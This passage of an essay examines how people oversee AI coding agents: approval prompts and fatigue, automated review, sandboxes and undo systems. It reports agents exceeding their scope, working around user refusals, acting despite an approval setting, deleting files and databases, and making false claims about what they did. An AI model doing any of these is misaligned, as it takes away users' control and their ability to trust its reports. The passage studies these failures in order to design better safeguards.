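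When a user must approve every action, nothing happens without their consent, but they are in control only if they read the prompt, understand what the action will do, recognise whether it serves the task, and refuse if it doesn't. A lapse at any step lets an unwanted action through. If a user manages each step 80 per cent of the time, they will stop only 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of unwanted actions.

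### A 97 per cent approval rate

Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Anthropic suggests that many of them click through by reflex. That may be right, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it, because most prompts are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

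| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 0.3 | 29.7 | 97% |
| Refuses every danger and 20 clumsy commands | 10 | 20 | 97% |

A perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of requests, more than Claude Code's users do. The last two reviewers approve requests at the same rate, although one stops every dangerous request and the other stops almost none.

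Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. The rate may partly reflect other things, because a plan gives a developer more to disagree with, and someone may reject a good plan to change one detail. Still, it shows that these users don't accept whatever appears on the screen. Rejecting a plan also changes more of what the agent does next than refusing a single command.

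Users' settings are better evidence of how many people have stopped reading the approval prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost any action.

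Users who turn off approval prompts know that nobody is checking the agent's actions, so they aren't under an illusion of control. The choice can still lead to damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval. These counts don't show how much acting without approval raised the risk, because the number of similar sessions that ended well is unknown.

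### Reading the prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who reached the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them, and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

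People who skim approval requests may still check the risky ones carefully. In the same survey, 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1 per cent said they would never give an agent root access, which is full control of the computer. If people skim only the harmless requests, a high approval rate is not a concern. But these were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may have overstated how careful they are.

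Anthropic's tester study is more informative because it recorded how people responded to a request known to be dangerous. The company hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Anthropic's automated review, in which a model checks an agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

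The automated review blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the review missed, or about 5 per cent, so adding a human check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. This low rate suggests that the commands the review missed were also harder for people to spot.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Another possible explanation is that the late figure includes more people who were careless from the start, because testers who clicked quickly reached their fiftieth prompt sooner.

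Anthropic designed the comparison and has a commercial interest in the results. It published them to justify making automated review the default, and it sells the tool partly on how long it can work unattended. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and people guarding their own files would probably do better. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, payment and feedback together roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected faulty advice, but a similar improvement here would raise 13.6 per cent to only about 27 per cent.

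Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. These users did have something at stake, but they had chosen their own settings, and a model graded the harm. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only, so if the safety system flagged more trivial incidents under automated review, that alone would lower the percentage for automated review.

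### What a prompt leaves out

A user can read an entire confirmation prompt and still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt did not include enough information about what the command would do.

Even a command the user has asked for can do more than they expect. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user told Claude Code to deploy a project with a particular tool. The agent ran the tool, which also overwrote some of the project's source code. The automated review had allowed the command because it matched the request exactly. *Shall We Approve?* proposes trying commands in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the working environment) and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. In this case, the report showed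 that a comment had replaced the source code.

A user can approve a harmful action because the prompt doesn't show the earlier steps that made it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the file contains data they prohibited the agent from sending.

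Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
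| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave more information, and they were only slightly more likely to refuse legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Spelling out the combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

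Better approval prompts also take longer to read. At 33.2 seconds each, reading 1,000 of them would take more than nine hours, which few people would keep up. The short descriptions would take about four and a half hours.

With the short description, these volunteers refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6 per cent that testers refused in Anthropic's study. The volunteers had only 12 decisions to make, and half the requests were unsafe. People may pay more attention when danger is common, although the tasks and participants also differed. Claude Code's users work in conditions closer to the testers', with many prompts and few dangers.

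### Approving what nobody asked for

Clear descriptions don't guarantee that people will refuse overreach. In August 2026, Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software, as described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Participants supervised an assistant that proposed 18 actions over a simulated day of email, errands and travel. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

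The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and using private data. For each category, they chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask first or could never act.

| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
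|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who approved each action blocked the most overreach, but about 40 per cent of it still went through. People who wrote rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rule-writers and the group with model review was less certain.

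The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had the user's explicit approval. Rules about private data are the clearest example. None of the required actions involved private data, so a "never" rule would have blocked two unwanted actions without affecting the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

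It isn't clear why the rule-writers approved so much when the assistant asked. People who had already banned a category never saw prompts about it, so those who did see them were more permissive. But that can't explain the whole difference, because the 39.6 per cent figure includes everything their rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

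Some of these approvals may have been good decisions. A user who hadn't asked for travel insurance may still be glad to buy it for $12, and approving an action brings it within the agent's authorised scope. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Counting every such approval as a failure would mean counting users who changed their minds as having lost control.

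Approvals that contradicted what people had said earlier are more worrying. Before the task, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. Rule-writers later saw 56 prompts asking them to approve overreaching actions of a kind they had said an assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may not have cared much because no real money or private data was at risk.

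Participants reported high control under all three designs, and the ratings didn't differ reliably between the groups. Their sense of control was therefore a poor guide to how much overreach a design would block.

### What yes and no cover

Refusing a request may give users less control than they expect. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while, Codex stopped asking and kept working. The practitioner thought it had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether the new approach respected them.

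When an agent can't take one action, the user often wants it to find another way. If it can't install a program, for example, the user may be happy for it to use one that is already installed. But a user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean that it shouldn't get the password from anywhere else either. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

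Approval can also cover more than the user intended. Another interviewee asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the entire workspace, and the agent used that permission to change other projects as well.

Repeated approval is an unreliable guide to what someone wants in future. Some research systems try to learn a user's preferences from past decisions. If the user approved requests in a hurry or without reading them, such a system would treat those approvals as lasting permission. Two of the interviewees described approving requests or skipping review to meet a deadline.

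### Approving less and interrupting more

People who stop approving individual actions haven't necessarily stopped supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how Claude Code users changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

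Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That could well be better supervision. A developer who ignores routine commands but notices that the agent has misunderstood the task probably does more good than one who clicks "allow" a hundred times. On this basis, Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action.

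Turning off the prompts may itself explain part of the increase in interruptions. A user who must approve each action can object by refusing it. Without prompts, the user can object while the agent is working only by interrupting, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean more supervision. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to test.

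Users also seem to interrupt mostly to guide the agent's work rather than to avert danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Like the 97 per cent approval rate, this figure is weak evidence of whether they are paying attention, because most turns may not need an interruption.

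*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides an independent check, using nearly 18,000 sessions shared voluntarily by open-source developers. In Claude Code, these developers interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They also objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46 per cent of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code. This supports the idea that people who delegate a lot still pay attention. The study doesn't test whether supervision improves with experience, because it didn't compare new users with experienced ones.

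Most of these objections came after the agent had finished a turn. That is usually soon enough to have the agent rewrite a bad function, but too late to stop an irreversible deletion. Interrupting the agent can also be too late, since a deletion like the one at PocketOS can finish in seconds. A permission prompt would have made the agent wait for the user's approval before deleting.

Supervising by watching also depends on noticing that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents whose work contained defects that produced no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but not in ways that would have exposed these defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

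### When a model reviews the actions

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. The reviewing model checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

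The user still writes the request and can interrupt the agent. They can also switch the review off, unless an administrator has fixed the setting. The user's own permission rules still apply, except those broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The user loses the chance to refuse each action, along with whatever they would have learned from the prompts. That chance was worth little to someone who approves almost every dangerous command, as most of the testers did.

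Automated review can increase the user's actual control by keeping the agent to the original request. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative powers, which a tired user might have approved, but the review caught the mismatch.

However, the reviewing model has access only to what the user has said and the parts of the task visible to it. One person may be happy for an assistant to read their bank transactions to plan a trip, while another would be appalled. In a study by He and colleagues, people expected a model's choices to resemble their own, so some users may assume that the reviewer's decisions will reflect preferences they have never stated.

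A model that reviews actions can refer some of them to the user. In Yan's experiment, the model approved eight required actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond what the user had requested. Users therefore kept the final say on every unrequested action while seeing ten prompts instead of 18. They approved 46.1 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3 per cent among people who saw every action. Fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably more careful, although 18 prompts in one short session probably weren't enough to tire anyone.

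Asking more often would also bring back some of the fatigue. gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's tests of an earlier version of the review. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The complete system wrongly flagged only 0.4 per cent but missed 17 per cent of the overeager cases. For 990 safe requests and 10 dangerous ones, the complete system would raise about four false alarms instead of 84, but would miss about one more dangerous request. With only 52 overeager cases in the sample, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

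Anthropic chose that balance, and users may not know that there was a choice. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the tester study if people read a few serious prompts more carefully than a long series of routine ones, but the study didn't test whether they do.

Users also need to know when a model is deciding for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to let a model decide in ways users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission. Its agent mode used a remote browser that had no permission settings, and it opened Gmail without asking.

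Michael and Roesner selected the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, but Claude still created an email draft without asking them. Their browser's technical log showed the action tagged "approvalRequired: false". An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who had chosen that setting would reasonably expect to be asked. The only way they found to stop this behaviour was to block the tool entirely. Codex, by contrast, had a visible switch for automated review, which was off by default.

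## Design: changing what users believe and what they can do

A chatbot setting called "Needs approval" is misleading if the chatbot sometimes acts without asking. The company could rename the setting to correct what users believe, or make the chatbot ask every time so that their existing belief is true.

A design can change what users believe about their control, how much control they actually have, or both. Suppose a user expects to recover from 90 out of 100 unwanted deletions but could really recover from 40. A warning that lowers the expectation to 50 narrows the gap between expectation and reality from 50 to 10 but doesn't save any files. Automatic backups that raise the real figure to 85 narrow the gap to 5 and prevent 45 losses. A reassuring message that raises the expectation to 95 widens the gap to 55. Narrowing the gap doesn't by itself protect users, since a user with no way to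 recover anything may already know it.

Of the designs already described, uncertainty wording and activation displays are meant to change what users believe. Letting users choose between suggested pictures gives them more control, while automated review and user-written rules change which actions go ahead.

### More feeling, same control

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave three groups of people the same 20 word puzzles in random order, without using any AI. They told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty based on their mistakes, and another that it would do so based on their heart rate and facial expressions, read through a webcam. The third group knew that the difficulty would not adapt.

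Afterwards, the 255 participants in the analysis rated how well the puzzles had adapted, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.30 for the mistakes group, 4.00 for the webcam group and 3.54 for people who knew that nothing would adapt. The first two groups therefore falsely believed that the puzzles had adapted, but only weakly, since their averages were close to the midpoint.

People in the mistakes group could have tested the claim by watching what happened after an error, but chance would often have misled them. Longer words made harder puzzles, and most words were of medium length, so someone who failed on an eight-letter word would usually get a shorter one next, as if the system were working.

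In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system. They thought they had done better with it, but their error rates didn't differ significantly.

Kosch and colleagues also describe work by Vaccaro and colleagues on settings for a social media feed. The settings did nothing, but they made people feel more in control. This is the closest parallel to the disconnected lift button.

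In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower people's expectations of a fake AI. In the laboratory, 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen, believing that an AI adjusted the pace in half of the trials. The researchers told roughly half of the participants that the system was unreliable and had worsened earlier users' performance. These participants were about as optimistic as those who had read a glowing description. On average, participants credited the AI with about 13 extra correct answers out of 200, but they gave only one or two more when they thought it was on.

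In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description. Some had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. They expected to get about three more answers right with the AI than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The others expected about 20 more. Making people take in a warning therefore helped, although those who had to answer the questions still expected the AI to make them faster.

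Both studies found false beliefs, but these were about how much an AI was helping, and the experimenters had planted them. Only 27 of the 64 people in the laboratory said afterwards they had fully believed in the system. Studies of working products have mostly found stronger feelings without showing that the feelings were wrong.

In *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, Lee, Hua and Alayoubi had 194 people ask Google's Gemini chatbot four controversial health questions. They invited some participants to customise the responses, told others to do so, and gave the rest no option to customise. Customising gave people a stronger sense of control, and those who felt more in control were more satisfied and found Gemini more credible.

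People who felt more in control were more inclined to check facts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. That is encouraging, but the study measured intentions, and people don't always check what they intend to. The stronger sense of control may also have been accurate, since customising does change the response. The increase in perceived credibility is harder to justify, because changing the style of a health claim doesn't make it more likely to be true.

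Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made it tedious to send a short prompt. People whose story prompts were shorter than 150 words had to make up the difference with physical effort, by holding down the send button for up to a minute in one version and moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times in the other.

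Among 29 participants, the median prompt grew from 15 words with an ordinary button to 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. The median rating of how much the story felt like their own rose from 28 out of 100 to 41 and 48, respectively. Participants also found the new versions more frustrating, and their median effort rating rose from 4 to 20. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to the task.

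The stories matched the longer prompts more closely, so people probably did have more influence over them. But feelings of ownership correlated more strongly with mental effort (0.50) than with prompt length (0.28). One participant felt "a slightly deeper connection" to the story after having to use the slider, which adds nothing to the story itself. In a second experiment, 30 people also saw AI-generated suggestions for expanding their prompts. The median prompt length rose to about 150 words with both the delay and the slider, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. The study shows a stronger feeling of ownership, some of which may have come from effort that had no effect on the story.

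### Controls that people can't check

Privacy settings in chatbots raise a similar problem because users can't see what happens to their data. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support to imagine a new chatbot with a control such as deleting a conversation or keeping it out of the model's training data. Each person considered four of nine controls and rated how each would change their willingness to use the chatbot and their sense of protection.

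Being able to delete conversations made people feel well protected. The odds of a higher protection rating were a quarter as great for the training opt-out as for deletion, partly because the opt-out alerted people to a use of their data that many hadn't considered. Processing on the user's own device also scored much lower than deletion. Some participants thought on-device processing would let them continue a conversation on another device, and others thought it would make the chatbot faster.

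This suggests that people can underestimate a useful control. If a conversation never leaves the user's phone, the company has no copy to delete. Deletion is easier to understand, but the user has to trust the company to do it.

In written comments, 116 participants (32.8 per cent) said privacy controls would help them be more open. Doubts that the controls would work as promised came from 121 participants, and 40 said both. One of them liked the idea of their secrets staying secret, but added, "I do not know if I actually believe this is true."

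These results show how protected people felt, but not whether they were mistaken. The controls were hypothetical, and the researchers asked people to assume they were available as described, so there was no actual protection to compare with the ratings. The results do show how a false belief could cause harm, since someone who confides more because there is a delete button is worse off if the company keeps a copy.

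### Time to think and places to look

Designs meant to reduce overtrust often slow people down. Researchers call some of these designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they are intended to make people think before accepting an answer. Joshi and Vogel describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which users had to wait before seeing an AI's suggestion. The wait encouraged analytical thinking and reduced overreliance.

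Later results suggest that the type of friction matters. Having to ask for the AI's advice made little difference in the experiment with film questions, perhaps because people could click a button without first thinking of their own answer.

A delay gives people time to think, but they may not use it. When Joshi and Vogel made people hold down the send button, 12 of the 29 participants lengthened their prompts after first trying to send them, typically by about 40 words. Another 16 held the button down and sent their prompts at the original length, and 15 of those prompts were below the 150-word threshold.

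Highlighting may help people use their time better by showing them where to look. According to Fortune (2024), researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this with 140 Accenture research professionals, who used text from ChatGPT to prepare two executive summaries. The text had varying amounts of highlighting, which marked passages as correct, possibly wrong or missing something. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that this kind of friction can increase accuracy without significantly increasing the time a task takes. The researchers concluded that a moderate level, with two kinds of highlighting, best balanced accuracy and efficiency, according to MIT Sloan.

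A product also needs software that can identify which passages to highlight. One approach is to highlight words to which the model gave a low probability. Passi and colleagues describe two early tests of this approach, with conflicting results. The highlights more than doubled the accuracy of people using a language model to research cars, especially when the model had made a mistake. The same kind of highlight didn't significantly improve the accuracy or speed of programmers using a model to complete code.

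A word can have a low probability just because several others would have worked as well, so highlighting low-probability words may lead people to check harmless wording. The programmers worked faster and produced better code when the highlights marked the parts most likely to need editing.

Highlighting can also make people overlook errors elsewhere. Suppose a summary contains ten errors and the tool highlights eight. A user who checks only the highlighted passages, and checks them perfectly, misses two. The highlighting helps someone who would otherwise have found five errors, but not a careful editor who would have found nine.

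Giving people extra information about an answer has had mixed effects too. In one experiment that Passi and colleagues describe, people agreed with 61 per cent of a model's wrong answers, but with 47 per cent when they also saw relevant background information. However, the background information made people more confident in their own judgement even when that judgement was wrong.

### Explaining how the tool works

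*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who understand a tool supervise it better. The study involved 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use an assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated suggestions and how the user's text and instructions affected them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

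The longer video taught people more about the assistant, but their letters had a higher error rate, by 0.67 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter from the longer-video group would have a higher error rate than one from the other group about 68 per cent of the time. These participants also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

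Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent. People who saw it rated the assistant as easier to use, but the difference wasn't significant after statistical correction. Language may also have played a part, since 42 per cent of the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions, but a study this small could easily miss one.

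Their pilot study of eight people had the opposite result. Errors appeared in 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed group, compared with 22 per cent in the other group. The main experiment is better evidence, but the conflicting results are a reason not to conclude that explanations generally make people careless.

The lack of benefit is less surprising than the apparent harm, because knowing that a language model wrote a suggestion doesn't help anyone spot a spelling mistake in it. All the participants noticed that some suggestions contained errors, so they already had the most useful information.

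The longer explanation also made no significant difference to how much control people felt they had. Both groups reported a lot of control, which they attributed to being able to ask for suggestions when they liked, edit the text and reject what they didn't want. They could in fact do all of these things, so they weren't wrong to feel in control, but some of them still left mistakes in the text.

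### Workspaces, access and undo

Designers can also give users more control over an agent without asking them to pay closer attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, examines why existing protections fail and describes YoloFS, a system meant to address those failures.

Isolated workspaces, or sandboxes, would help with harm outside the agent's project, which occurred in 42 per cent of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the study. They don't protect the files inside the workspace, which the agent usually must be able to change.

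Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, such as running tests. Some tools then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers can lead users to turn the sandbox off. Of the six agent tools the researchers compared, two had a sandbox on by default, three had one that users had to turn on, and one had none.

Limits on an agent's access work best when they apply to files rather than commands. A tool that blocks "rm", the usual delete command on Linux and macOS, may still let the agent delete the same file through Python. The researchers found this kind of problem in 52 of the 290 reports, where a filter checked a command's wording but not its effect. A rule that makes a folder read-only applies whichever command the agent uses.

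Users can't always predict which files an agent will need, so YoloFS lets them decide on access while the agent is working. If a program tries to open a file in an area the user has marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and prompts the user about that file. The user can allow or refuse the access once, or make the answer a lasting rule. The agent can't change these rules.

YoloFS also keeps the agent's changes separate from the user's real files. It saves edited versions elsewhere, and files the agent deletes disappear only from the agent's view of the disk. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. At the end, the user sees a list of the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them to the real files.

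The researchers tested YoloFS with 11 tasks that looked routine but had hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, but the original files were still intact.

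On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user's input an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 without it. This improvement in safety therefore didn't depend on asking users more questions.

A scripted program played the user in these tests, so they show what people could do with YoloFS without testing whether they would do it. In one of the three tasks where the agent accepted the damage, a script copied a project's source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent saw the deletion and assumed it was a normal part of the job. A user reviewing the changes might make the same mistake, especially at the end of a long list. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, although checking one list of actual changes may be easier than judging dozens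 of commands in advance.

YoloFS has other limits. It runs on Linux, and it controls files on the user's computer, so it wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting a database through another company's service. It also can't undo the leak of a password that an agent has already read and sent; it can only ask the user for permission before the agent reads the file.

Many people already have a partial undo, such as Git. But Git doesn't save files the user has told it to ignore, and it normally keeps its history in a folder that the agent can damage, as happened to the developer who lost 48,000 files. Of the reported cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair and 31 per cent were easy to reverse. People are probably more likely to report permanent losses, so the true share of such losses may be lower.

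### One deletion request under three designs

Suppose a student asks an agent to delete the old drafts of her thesis. The folder contains 30 old drafts and the current version, which she named "draft_final". The agent assumes every file with "draft" in its name is old.

A student reads a warning that an AI agent may delete files by mistake, and she clicks "continue". Her beliefs about the agent are now more accurate, but it still deletes her thesis. The warning gives her more control only if it leads her to do something, such as copying her files first.

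With a preview, she sees the names of all 31 files before the agent deletes anything, so she can save her thesis if she reads as far as "draft_final" and realises what it is. A preview that shows only "delete files matching draft" would be much less useful. Even the full list could give her a false sense of control if she skims it and assumes she would have noticed a problem.

If the software saves a snapshot of the folder before the agent deletes the thesis, the user can recover it without having spotted the mistake in advance. She only has to notice the deletion before the snapshot expires and know that she can go back. If she doesn't know about the snapshot, she has more control than she thinks, and she may start rewriting a thesis she could have restored.

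Here is how the designs might compare over 1,000 such requests, 20 of which would delete something important. The figures are invented. They assume that people catch half of the mistakes in a preview and can recover from nine in ten mistakes with a snapshot.

| Design | Permanent losses |
|---|---|
| Warning that nobody acts on | 20 |
| Preview | 10 |
| Snapshot | 2 |
| Preview and snapshot | 1 |

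If each preview took ten seconds to read, people would spend nearly three hours reading them to prevent ten losses. They need to think about a snapshot only after something has gone wrong. The last row is probably too optimistic, because someone who doesn't read previews may also be slow to notice a missing file.

Users can't rely on the agent to tell them when to use a snapshot. In 68 per cent of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11 per cent it made false claims about what it had done. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10 per cent noticed it only later. Unnoticed harm rarely gets reported, so late discoveries are probably more common than this. A snapshot that lasts for a month is therefore much more useful than one that disappears when the user closes the program.

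### Do safeguards encourage risk-taking?

A user who knows that mistakes are reversible may give an agent riskier jobs or check its work less. Some evidence supports this concern. Kloft and colleagues describe an earlier study by Villa and colleagues in which people made riskier decisions when they had high expectations of an AI system that was supposed to enhance their abilities. The system was a sham and gave them no help.

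Kwesi and colleagues cite research on a "control paradox", in which giving people more control over their data can lead them to disclose more and end up at greater risk. Their own participants' comments about being more open fit this pattern, although nobody in the study disclosed anything. In the Penn State experiment, by contrast, people who felt more in control were more inclined to check facts.

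None of these studies gave people a working feature to undo an agent's actions. A direct test would separately vary whether people have such a feature and whether they believe they have one, then measure the risks they take and what they lose.

A good safeguard can leave people better off even if they take more risks. In the thesis example, snapshots cut permanent losses from 20 to 2 per 1,000 requests, so people would have to make ten times as many requests to lose as much as before. People would also benefit from some of those extra requests, because they could safely hand over work they used to do themselves. If the safeguard is fake, taking more risks leads to more losses.

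The problem is harder when a safeguard works but people expect it to cover more than it does. Someone who gets used to undoing an agent's changes to files might also let it send emails, even though restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email.

Users may turn off protection that blocks their work. In one of the 290 reports, a user turned off delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. With a snapshot, the user could have let the agent delete the duplicates and still recovered everything else.

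## Responsibility and law: who must keep control and who answers when it fails

Many people would at least partly blame the user who turned off delete protection in Cursor for what the agent then deleted. It is harder to decide whether to blame a user who only chose the tool and wrote the request.

### Does directing a tool mean controlling it?

A common view is that whoever directs a tool is responsible for what it does, because people are responsible for what they control and directing a tool is a way of controlling it. Directing a hammer nearly always does mean controlling it, but a person directing a generative AI tool may control some outcomes and not others. For example, a user who tells an agent to tidy a folder may have little control over which files it discards.

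Users may still be responsible for outcomes they couldn't control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because responsibility is traced back to an earlier choice. Similarly, a user can't stop an AI agent's deletion that takes nine seconds, but decided earlier what the agent could access and whether to keep a backup.

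Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the danger when they made the choice. Drivers know what alcohol does, but if somebody secretly drugs a driver's tea, responsibility shifts to that person. PocketOS's owners fall in between, since they could have checked what their access token allowed. A user who relied on a company's false promise that every deletion needs approval would be closer to the driver whose tea was drugged.

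Deserving blame is also different from having to pay. Employers often have to pay for an employee's mistake even when they did nothing wrong. A court could likewise make a company pay for an AI agent's mistake that nobody could have prevented.

### Users who hold themselves responsible

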